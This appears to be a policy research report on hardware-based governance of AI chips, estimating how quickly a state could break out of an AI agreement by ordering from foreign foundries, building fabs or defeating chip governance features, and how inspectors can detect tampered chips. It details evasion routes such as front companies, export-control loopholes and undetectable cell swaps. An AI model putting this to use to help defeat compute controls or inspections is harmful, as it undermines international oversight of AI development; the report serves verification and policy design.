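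Running a trained model is easier than training one, because separate groups of chips can serve separate users and rarely have to communicate with each other. When a model writes text, memory bandwidth usually limits its speed more than arithmetic does, and bandwidth depends less on how small the fab can make a chip's features. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a dollar buys as much memory bandwidth in an Ascend 950DT as in Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much arithmetic. A state that had stolen or downloaded a capable model could therefore run it on trailing-edge chips at a useful scale, if it accepted slower answers and a much larger electricity bill.

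## How soon could a state with no fabs do it?

Most countries have no fab that could make an accelerator. A government in that position can order from a foreign foundry or build its own fab. If the design is ready and the foundry accepts the order, 100,000 accelerators would take about 9 to 15 months. A new fab would take at least three years, and probably more than ten if foreign companies refused to sell the chipmaking machines.

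### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

The best evidence about foreign foundries comes from Huawei. China has fabs, but in this case Huawei did what a company in a country without them would have to do.

In 2020 the United States barred foundries that use American technology from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made a large AI die for Sophgo, a small Chinese design firm linked to Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining machines. The die was the main computing part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators. According to TechSpot, Sophgo had presented the blueprints as its own. The US House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and values the wafers at roughly $500 million. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

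Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Both numbers are consistent with the order's value of $500 million, which buys 50,000 7 nm wafers at about $10,000 each. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer, so a yield between 55 and 75% gives 2.2 to 3 million good dies.

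That is far more than a breakout needs. An Ascend 910C has two of these dies and does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so matching the rated speed of 100,000 H100s takes about 254,000 dies. Huawei got roughly ten times that many. The wafers for 254,000 dies would have cost only about $50 million.

The scheme ran for between ten months and nearly two years before TechInsights exposed it in October 2024 by taking apart a 910B and finding a TSMC die inside. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that the die matched the one TSMC was making for Sophgo, and that TSMC suspended shipments. But nobody could recover the dies already in China. A year later, TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in samples of the 910C, alongside older HBM, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

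TechInsights could take apart Huawei's accelerators because Huawei sells them. If a government kept every chip in its own guarded data centre, outsiders couldn't do the same, so a similar order might go unnoticed for longer.

### Why the checks failed

Under American rules from late 2023, foundries were already supposed to treat any order for a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign and investigate it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, later conceded that a restricted chip can have fewer transistors. The Sophgo die probably had fewer. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes with a similar process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At that density, the Sophgo die's 665 mm² would hold about 44 billion.

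TSMC also exported the dies unpackaged, so it did not see the memory or the second die that Huawei would put beside them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file. Still, TSMC could have asked why a small company known mainly for its links to mining hardware wanted such a large and expensive AI die.

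TSMC may be fined for the mistake, and the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, or about $1 billion.

### Would the same order pass today?

Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any logic chip they make at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. Exporting it then requires an American licence, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- BIS has approved the designer. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. A designer can also count as "authorised" if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, has no Chinese parent, and lets the foundry report its orders to BIS each quarter.
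- The foundry packages the chip outside China and confirms that the finished part has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count.

The limit for parts without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The foundry also has to complete a vetting form for each authorised designer, with questions about whether the company is legitimate and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

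For a year and a half, it was unclear whether these checks were legally binding. They depended on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had brought back the conditions that Huawei exploited. The House committee's chair, John Moolenaar, also wanted the ambiguity resolved, but believed that foundries including TSMC had kept following the rule.

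In November 2026 the United States formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry checks. The two exceptions based on transistor counts no longer cover designers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, other countries of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into parts below the limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

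Sophgo's order would therefore not pass today without an American licence. A front company in a friendly country would have a better chance if it could hide its owners. Until 31 December 2026, it can count as authorised without applying to BIS. After that, it must have applied for approval, and its authorised status lasts 180 days, according to BIS (2026). A fab can process a large batch of wafers in that time, so the company might only have to maintain its false identity for six months.

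Foundries can easily count the transistors in a customer's layout, but under an AI agreement they would need to confirm that the layout contains a working governance feature, which is harder.

### How long a foreign order would take

At the rates assumed earlier, a state with a finished design for the foundry's process would need about nine months to get 100,000 one-die accelerators. A new customer might also spend up to six months on vetting and waiting for production slots, for a total of 9 to 15 months. Designing a new accelerator would add 9 to 24 months.

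The state would also need memory and packaging, and the suppliers of both might ask what the order was for. Huawei could have its dies packaged in China, and Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei had to hide the purpose of only its order for dies. A country with no chip industry would have to hide the purpose of three large orders, for dies, memory and packaging.

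Ordering chips from foreign foundries is nearly useless once a state has openly withdrawn, so the state has to receive its chips before it announces the withdrawal. TSMC stopped supplying Russia within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the companies that designed Russia's best processors, Baikal Electronics and MCST, lost their manufacturer.

### How long it takes to build a fab

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020. On average, they took 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production.

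| Region | Average time | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 days | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 22 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days | 23 |
| China | 701 days | 23 |
| Americas | 736 days | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days | 26 |

These averages leave out permits and planning. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Semiconductor Digest gives 38 months for a fab in the United States and 34 in Europe, including permits and design, compared with about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan.

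Even experienced chipmakers fall behind schedule when building fabs. Samsung planned to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, but now expects mass production in 2027. TrendForce reported that Intel had pushed its Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026, and in February 2025 Intel postponed it again, to 2030 or 2031. TSMC announced a one-year delay in Arizona but started production there in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. Many of these delays had commercial causes, such as weak demand or late subsidies, which would matter less to a government in a hurry.

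A finished fab also has to reach a usable yield. TSMC did this quickly in Arizona because it was copying a process it had run for years in Taiwan, with many of the same engineers. A new company would find it hard to hire people with that experience. According to SemiAnalysis, nearly 90% of TSMC's employees and 88% of its managers are Taiwanese.

### Rapidus, India and Russia

Rapidus in Japan has had about as much help as a newcomer could hope for. It has 2 nm technology from IBM, EUV machines from ASML, a strong domestic supply industry and heavy government funding. The company was founded in August 2022 and broke ground in September 2023. Its pilot line started in April 2025, 19 months after breaking ground, which is the Japanese average.

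Progress has been slower since the pilot line started. After its latest delay, Rapidus won't make chips for AI data centres until at least three years after that start. By the earlier estimate, it would have 100,000 accelerators nearly seven years after its founding. Rapidus estimates that reaching mass production will cost around ¥5 trillion in total, or more than $30 billion.

India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers but has struggled to get a commercial fab. In 2014 the government approved two fab projects, but neither was built. It launched a new $10 billion subsidy programme in December 2021. The largest early proposal, a $19.5 billion venture between Vedanta and Foxconn, collapsed when Foxconn withdrew in July 2023. Tata then broke ground on a fab at Dholera in March 2024, using technology from the Taiwanese foundry PSMC, with a target of first chips in December 2026. Even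 if Tata meets that date, the first chip will come five years after the programme's launch and will be made on a 28 nm or older process.

The Dholera fab has a budget of about $11 billion for 50,000 wafers a month. A breakout at 28 nm could manage with 1,000 a month, but even a line that small needs at least one of each type of machine, so it might cost $1 billion or $2 billion. Most governments could afford that.

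Russia shows what happens when a country can't buy the machines. It had trouble even before the sanctions of 2022. In 2008 a state bank lent €815 million to Angstrem-T, which planned to make chips near Moscow with used equipment from AMD, but the company was bankrupt by 2019. Since 2022 Russia has tried to build its own lithography machines. It finished the first in 2024. That machine prints 350 nm features, which were state of the art in the mid-1990s. A 130 nm machine was due in 2026.

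Russia's longer-term plans have slipped. In 2022, a research institute in Nizhny Novgorod planned to have a 7 nm-capable machine by 2028. The institute's 2025 roadmap instead had a 40 nm machine arriving between 2026 and 2028, and machines for chips below 10 nm between 2033 and 2036. Since the original target slipped by at least five years between 2022 and 2025, the new dates are probably optimistic too.

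### Time ranges

The 28 nm row is for the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because a much larger cluster of such slow chips would be impractical. The other rows are for 100,000 accelerators. Every row applies only if the state can get any memory and packaging it needs.

| Route | Time from the decision |
|---|---|
| Foreign foundry, finished design | 9–15 months |
| Foreign foundry, new design | 18–39 months |
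| New 28 nm fab with foreign machines and technology | 3–6 years |
| New leading-edge fab with foreign machines and technology | 4–10 years |
| New fab with domestic machines | more than 10 years |

The low end for a leading-edge fab assumes that a company like TSMC builds and runs it, in which case the government may not control it. The high end assumes a company that starts as Rapidus did, but in a country without Japan's supply industry. AI would probably speed up construction and the delivery of machines less than it speeds up design.

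A government could also build a fab openly while still in the agreement, let inspectors in, and make only compliant chips. If it later withdrew, it would already have a working fab, and most of the years in the table would have passed without any violation.

### Why a state would probably try something else first

A state with no fabs could get existing accelerators much sooner than it could make its own. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). A billion dollars buys 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each. Chips sold before an agreement would have no strong governance features, but the state would have to defeat the features on later chips before it could use those chips freely.

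Renting chips is even quicker. Until last month, American export controls did not stop foreign data centres from renting computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The restriction covers companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, so most other governments can still rent as much as they can pay for.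 But the owner can cut off a tenant at any time, and any governance features on the chips would still work.

An ally with leading-edge fabs could re-run or revise a design in roughly 6 to 19 months, based on the earlier estimates for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. But the ally would risk its own access to machines and materials, and it might want the chips for itself. Russia's most likely partner would be China, whose fabs can't make enough accelerators for Chinese companies.

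## When is making new chips quicker than defeating deployed ones?

If a state has a fab and wants tens of thousands of accelerators, making new chips is usually quicker than opening every deployed chip to defeat its governance feature. If the state can defeat the feature with software, doing that is quicker at almost any scale. A state without a fab will usually do better with the chips it already has.

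### Two formulas

Defeating a feature takes research once, then work on each chip. The time in months to unlock *N* accelerators is

*T*(defeat) = *F* + *N* ÷ *U*

*F* is the time it takes to find a method that works, and *U* is the number of chips the state can unlock per month. A software method can be copied to every chip, so *U* is enormous and the total is little more than *F*. If someone has to open each enclosure, then

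*U* = workstations × chips opened per workstation per month × share of chips that still work afterwards

For new chips, the equivalent formula is

*T*(make) = *L* + *N* ÷ *R*

*L* is the whole wait for the first finished chip, from redesign to packaging, and *R* is the monthly output. The two times are equal when

*N* = (*L* − *F*) ÷ (1/*U* − 1/*R*)

In the typical case, research takes less time than *L*, but the state unlocks chips more slowly than a fab can make them. Defeating the features is quicker if the state needs fewer chips than this number, and making new chips is quicker if it needs more. If research takes less time than *L* and the state can unlock chips faster than the fab makes them, defeating the features is always quicker. If research takes longer than *L* and unlocking is also slower than production, making new chips is always quicker.

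### How hard are the features to defeat?

Nobody has sold an accelerator with a strong governance feature, so the best evidence comes from other security chips. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) reports that a researcher named Tarnovsky spent six months and $200,000 extracting the secrets from an Infineon TPM, and notes that a successful physical attack like this compromises only one device. Tarnovsky's result is therefore a data point for *F* but is little help in estimating *U*.

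Even *F* is hard to predict. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), which is about smart cards, says an attack may cost only a fraction of what the chip cost to develop. But the necessary experts are scarce, and the attack may fail for a long time or never work.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost of each additional device hard to estimate. Researchers disagree about whether a state could defeat thousands of them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) calls this economically implausible even for highly capable states, and considers a compromised design or factory the more serious threat. Petrie and Aarne can imagine that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of experts to the problem and then disable the features systematically.

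Petrie and Aarne's scenario seems plausible on cost alone. If unlocking a chip cost $5,000, unlocking 100,000 would cost $500 million, a fifth of the price of 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each. A state in a breakout can't buy more chips at any price, so it might pay far more than that. The harder limits are probably skilled staff, equipment and the share of chips that survive the process.

A strong enough feature could also be too expensive to defeat. Petrie's off-switch, which has thousands of blocks on each chip, is meant to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. To do that, it would have to raise the average cost of unlocking a chip, including research, above $100,000. Petrie considers protection against a state a more ambitious goal.

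### A worked example

This example uses the following assumptions:

- The state has a fab and its own chip designers. It needs three months to remove the feature from a current design and six more to get the first chips, so *L* is 9 months.
- It can make 30,000 accelerators a month, which takes about 1,000 wafers at a 50% yield.
- Research takes 6 months, as it did for Tarnovsky.
- The state has 100 workstations. Each opens one chip per day, 25 days a month, and 80% of the chips still work afterwards, so *U* is 2,000.
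- It holds as many deployed chips as it needs.

The figures for workstations, speed and survival are placeholders, because nobody has published real ones. With these numbers, the crossover is at

*N* = (9 − 6) ÷ (1/2,000 − 1/30,000) ≈ 6,400 accelerators

Both routes would deliver that many in about nine months. For 100,000 accelerators, making takes about 12 months and defeating takes 56.

The table shows how the result changes with the method of defeat. Making 100,000 chips takes 12 months in every row.

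| Method of defeat | Research | Unlocked per month | Defeating is quicker for | Time to unlock 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 6 months | all chips within days | any number | 6 months |
| Opening each chip, 1,000 workstations | 6 months | 20,000 | up to 180,000 | 11 months |
| Opening each chip, 100 workstations | 6 months | 2,000 | up to 6,400 | 56 months |
| Stronger enclosure, 100 workstations | 12 months | 200 | no number | over 40 years |

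Whether making new chips is quicker depends heavily on how many people and machines the state can put to work. With about 800 workstations, defeating the features on 100,000 existing chips would take as long as making 100,000 new ones. A government that treats the breakout as a national emergency might manage that many workstations, though it would have to train most of the staff.

A larger fab matters mainly when unlocking is fast. With 1,000 workstations, raising the state's output from 30,000 to 150,000 accelerators a month would lower the crossover, above which making chips is quicker, from 180,000 chips to about 69,000. With 100 workstations, the crossover would hardly move because it is already only a few thousand chips.

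The state can also unlock existing chips while it makes new ones. With 100 workstations, doing both would get it to 100,000 chips less than two weeks sooner than the fab alone. With 1,000 workstations, it would take just under 10 months, compared with 11 or 12 for either route alone.

### How many chips the state already holds

A state can't unlock more chips than it has. If a fifth of the chips break in the process, it needs 125,000 to end up with 100,000 unlocked ones. A state that holds only 20,000 has to make or acquire the rest, however good its unlocking method is.

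Chips sold before governance features existed have no features to defeat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the world's frontier AI chips to China. If an agreement took effect tomorrow, a state could hide some of its older chips, which would be quicker than making new ones or defeating the features on deployed ones.

Chips without governance features will remain in use in frontier development for years. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that chips with built-in features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace them after a manufacturer starts work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter estimates of two to five years for new chips and one to three for adding secure enclosures to existing ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns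 that the stock of chips without features keeps growing in the meantime. The choice between making new chips and defeating the features on deployed ones will therefore matter most in the 2030s, unless states retrofit or collect the older chips first.

### How soon a lapsed licence bites

Licence length determines how much computing power the state loses while it waits, though it doesn't appear in either formula. Suppose a state withdraws and only then starts its six months of research. With three-month licences, its chips could be out of use for as little as three months. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to repair a broken connection to the authoriser. With those licences, the chips would be out of use for nearly all six months.

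A quick lapse also makes defeating the features more valuable to a state with many chips. If a million accelerators stop working, the fab in the example would need 42 months to replace them, but a software defeat would restore them all at once. Such a state would probably look for a software flaw even while its fab was making new chips.

It could also do the research before it withdraws. Petrie and Aarne note that a few missing devices could plausibly pass as lost, and research needs only a few. If both the research and the chip design were finished by the day of withdrawal, *F* would be zero and *L* would be six months. The crossover with 100 workstations would then double to about 13,000.

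### How strong the features are, and whether the state has a fab

Stronger features raise *F* and lower *U* but don't affect *L* or *R*, so they make manufacturing relatively more attractive without making it faster. Once defeating the features takes longer than making new chips, a state with a fab will switch to making chips, and strengthening the features further gains the verifier almost no time. In the example, that point comes at 12 months for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Past that point, the verifier would do better to spend its money on watching fabs.

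Stronger features continue to help against a state without a fab, because building one would be quicker only if the features took years to defeat. Even a 28 nm fab takes at least three years to build. In that time, the state could do six months of research and then use 100 workstations to unlock 60,000 chips.

Being able to sign firmware matters as much as having a fab. If a feature exists only in firmware and the chip's designer cooperates, *F* might be a few weeks for the United States with Nvidia's chips or for China with Huawei's.

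If a state is acting in secret, deployed chips may be harder for others to watch than new production. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because so few fabs make the chips. However, a state that takes chips from a monitored data centre has to explain where they went.

### Is a year long enough?

Whether a 12-month delay is useful depends on how much time other states need to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. In its example, at the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding computing power. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs when this time falls below 6.9 months.

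Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the cheating country in the model can use its computers from the first day. If governance features forced it to spend 12 months making chips first, and its rival noticed early, the rival would have 12 extra months to respond, nearly twice the minimum in Gan's example. If the cheating country had secretly found a software flaw before withdrawing, the rival would lose almost all of that extra time.

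### Do features push buyers towards other chips?

The comparison so far uses a fixed fab size and a fixed number of deployed chips. Critics of mandatory features say the features would change both, because buyers would avoid chips that a foreign government could switch off. Companies that sell chips without the features would then grow, and their governments could break out sooner. Ansari expects importing countries to resist remote shutdown because it would give a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, power over other countries' infrastructure.

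Critics usually cite China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20. On 31 July 2025, weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip (hidden ways to access or control it). The regulator referred to American proposals for tracking exported chips but gave no public evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied in a blog post that the company's chips have backdoors, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued against adding such functions in future, partly because they would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Its main precedent was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt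 communications while letting the government read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says its existence alone reduced users' confidence. Nvidia accepts monitoring and diagnostic software if the user knows about it and consents.

Nvidia has a commercial interest here, and its argument applies most strongly to secret controls held by one government. Under an agreement, states could publish the design and require several governments to approve a shutdown, which would address part of the objection. A buyer might still prefer a chip that nobody else can disable.

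### What China has bought since

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. In July 2026, Beijing was considering letting them buy about 200,000 H200s, a faster chip than the H20. That was less than half of what they had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

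Few of the H200s have reached mainland China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reports that by November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in.

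Chinese companies have moved more of their spending to domestic accelerators (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*), but demand for Nvidia's chips remains strong enough to support large mark-ups. In November Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

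### Was China leaving anyway?

The main reply to the critics is that China was replacing foreign chips long before anyone proposed off-switches for accelerators. In 1999 it prohibited the sale of foreign encryption products, a rule that later affected TPMs, and in 2016 Chinese companies licensed AMD's processor design through joint ventures. Industry observers quoted by Ma in the state-run *Global Times* say the replacement will continue whether the United States tightens or eases its export controls. The history supports them, although a state newspaper has reason to print that view.

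Extra demand also can't quickly produce more Chinese chips. SMIC's fabs are close to full, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. If governance features on American chips drove away another 100,000 orders next year, Chinese companies would mostly wait longer or pay more. Over five or ten years, though, higher prices and guaranteed customers could pay for new fabs. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development. Mandatory features might have a similar effect, but the model doesn't measure how buyers respond to them.

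Chinese companies asked for more than twice as many H200s as Beijing considered allowing, so the backdoor allegations didn't deter most of them. Beijing's import restrictions, rather than a lack of demand, keep the chips out. Beijing's motive is harder to identify, because it would restrict imports whether it feared a kill switch or wanted to protect Huawei's sales. Chinese companies are allowed to use the chips abroad, which fits protecting Huawei slightly better, since a kill switch would work there too. But Beijing might worry less about a shutdown outside its territory.

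The H20 dispute also can't show how buyers would respond to a real off-switch, since there is no public evidence that the chip has one. A better test would be to follow buyers who can choose freely between similar chips with and without a feature. Nvidia's new location-tracking requirement for overseas cloud companies could provide such a test. If those companies start buying more accelerators from AMD or other suppliers without such a requirement, and American cloud companies don't, that would be the first good evidence for the critics' view.

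## Can inspectors tell whether a finished chip matches the approved design?

An inspector can usually tell within hours that a chip has no governance feature. If the feature is present but doesn't work, the chance of detection depends on who tampered with it. Inspectors with good microscopes have a fair chance of catching a fab that changed an approved design, at least if the feature is a small block. Nobody has yet demonstrated a reliable way to catch a designer who hid a flaw in the approved design itself.

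### The check, step by step

The inspectors start with a finished chip and three files from its designer: the layout, the netlist and the source code that describes the logic. They work backwards from the chip to the source code.

1. **Delayer the chip.** Technicians free the die from its package, then grind or etch away one layer at a time. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can only do it to a sample.
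2. **Image each layer.** A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and takes thousands of small pictures, which software stitches into a map.
3. **Compare the map with the approved layout.** This catches a fab that added, removed or replaced circuits.
4. **Confirm that the layout implements the approved netlist.** Software works out from the shapes which transistors the chip has and how they connect. This catches a designer who changed the layout after the inspectors approved the netlist.
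5. **Confirm that the netlist has no hidden flaw.** Inspectors compare it with the source code and look for anything that could bypass the feature or turn it off. This catches a decoy.

If the inspectors trust the designer, they can stop after comparing the images with the layout. If they don't, the last step, checking that the design makes the feature work, is the hardest because they have no known-correct design to compare it with. The chip, layout, netlist and code can all match even if the feature does nothing.

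### Forty changes hidden in four chips

The best public test of the image comparison is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which examined four chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small building blocks that each do one simple operation, with filler cells in the gaps. The team couldn't alter finished chips, so the chips' designer altered ten cells in each layout file. Four of the changes replaced a logic cell with filler, which made it look as if the fab had added a cell to the real chip. The other six replaced a logic cell with one of a different kind. The rest of the team then searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

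The team worked from the back of the die. They milled away most of the silicon, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide, and imaged the lowest layer, where the transistors are. Software then lined up the images with the layout file, cropped each cell from the images, and compared it with another cell of the same type.

| Process | Cells | Area | Microscope time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False flags |
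|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes in total and wrongly flagged 517 of 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

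They found every added cell, but this is less reassuring for governance features than for other kinds of tampering. Someone who wants a chip to leak secrets usually has to add circuits, which need room. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, point out that a fab can't enlarge the die without the designer noticing, and that moving existing circuits might break the chip. Designers can make adding circuits harder by filling the gaps around important circuits, although every existing defence that Trippel and colleagues tested left some openings. A fab that only wants to disable a feature can replace a cell or cut a wire, neither of which needs spare room.

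### Cells that look alike from behind

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the Bochum images with a better method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They looked at vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they overlaid 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed the noise. They then flagged a cell if its dots matched another type better than the type named in the layout file.

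This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team missed. It wrongly flagged 30 cells at 90 nm, more than 5,000 at 65 nm, 16 at 40 nm and 91 at 28 nm. The software misclassified bright spots in the 65 nm images as vias. The original method had only six false flags among replaced cells on that chip, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together.

Some cells with different functions had identical patterns of vias, so even a careful inspector could not tell them apart in these images. There was one such pair at 90 nm, none at 65 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm. In most of these pairs, the two cells do opposite things, so swapping one for the other can turn a "no" into a "yes". In a design that Dorschel and colleagues altered but never manufactured, a handful of swaps was enough to defeat a security check in a small processor without moving any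 wires.

Smaller processes seem to make the problem worse. On a scale from 0 (no vias match) to 1 (all match), the average similarity between cells of equal width was 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue because denser cells have more regular patterns, but they studied only one 28 nm library and nothing newer.

A designer can fix this by leaving the look-alike cells out of the design. The fab still has them in its library, but every cell in the approved layout looks different from anything the fab could substitute for it. At 28 nm, this meant avoiding nine types of cell, with small overheads of 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power.

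Dorschel and colleagues intend this for designs that the inspectors already trust. A verifier could also impose it on an untrusted designer, since software can easily search a layout file for forbidden cells. That would stop the fab from making hidden swaps later, but the designer could still hide a flaw in the approved layout.

### What the back of the chip doesn't show

Both studies examined only the lowest layer of the chip. The wires that connect the cells are in a dozen or more layers above it. If a fab left every cell of a governance feature in place but cut the wires from the feature to the rest of the chip, the method used in Bochum would not detect the change. Changing only the upper wiring is also one of the fastest ways for a state to get altered chips, so inspectors need to check for it.

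To catch a cut wire, inspectors have to delayer the chip from the front and image the wiring. Dorschel and colleagues consider this harder and more expensive. The layers contain many materials, which makes them difficult to remove cleanly, and the software has to trace the outlines of wires instead of locating dots. There seems to be no public test for altered wiring as careful as the one for altered cells. But inspectors mostly need to follow the feature's own connections from end to end, so they don't have to image all of the wiring in fine detail.

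Some changes have no visible shape. Fabs dope silicon, adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts, and a fab could change how a transistor behaves by doping it differently. Special microscope techniques can reveal this, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them across an entire die would be costly. Inspectors would also have to read any settings that were written into the chip during testing.

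### From a test chip to a large accelerator

The four Bochum chips had less than 6 mm² of imaged area in total, while the H100's die is 814 mm² and has much smaller features. No one has published how long it takes to image a whole accelerator at 5 nm or below, so the figures here are extrapolations.

At 28 nm, the microscope took about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that speed, one layer of an 814 mm² die would take 3.5 years. The closest wires on a 5 nm-class chip are about a third as far apart as on a 28 nm chip, so imaging them as sharply takes about nine times as many pixels. One layer would then take about 31 years with one microscope, or nearly four months with 100. The upper wiring layers are coarser and would take less time.

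Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the medical technology trade fair COMPAMED that a better microscope than the one in Bochum costs millions of dollars. At an assumed $5 million each, 100 microscopes would cost $500 million, which is a lot for an inspection agency but only a fifth of the price of 100,000 H100s.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to speed up the work by doing more in parallel:

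- For a chip with a dozen layers, take a dozen copies, strip each one down to a different layer, and image them all at once.
- Image several copies of the same layer at the same time. Inspectors need more than one copy anyway to separate real changes from noise.
- Divide each layer among many electron beams. The machines that write lithography masks already use up to 260,000 beams, although reading a surface with that many would be a different engineering problem.

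All of these use up more chips and more equipment. They also don't shorten the preparation, and a clumsy etch can ruin a sample.

False flags would be manageable. The improved method wrongly flagged about 62 cells per million at 28 nm. At that rate, an accelerator with around five billion cells would produce about 300,000 false flags. At a minute each, checking them would take one person two and a half working years, or a team of 30 about a month. Checking a second copy of the chip would eliminate most flags caused by dust, because the dust would be in different places.

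Inspectors would save the most by scanning only the part of the chip that contains the governance feature, which Baker and colleagues also propose. One microscope would take about two weeks to scan each layer of a 1 mm² feature. A dozen microscopes, each scanning one of a dozen layers on a separate chip, could cover the whole feature in about two weeks, plus preparation time. At the same assumed price, the microscopes would cost $60 million. Several governments could afford this today, but they would still need to show that the method works at 5 nm.

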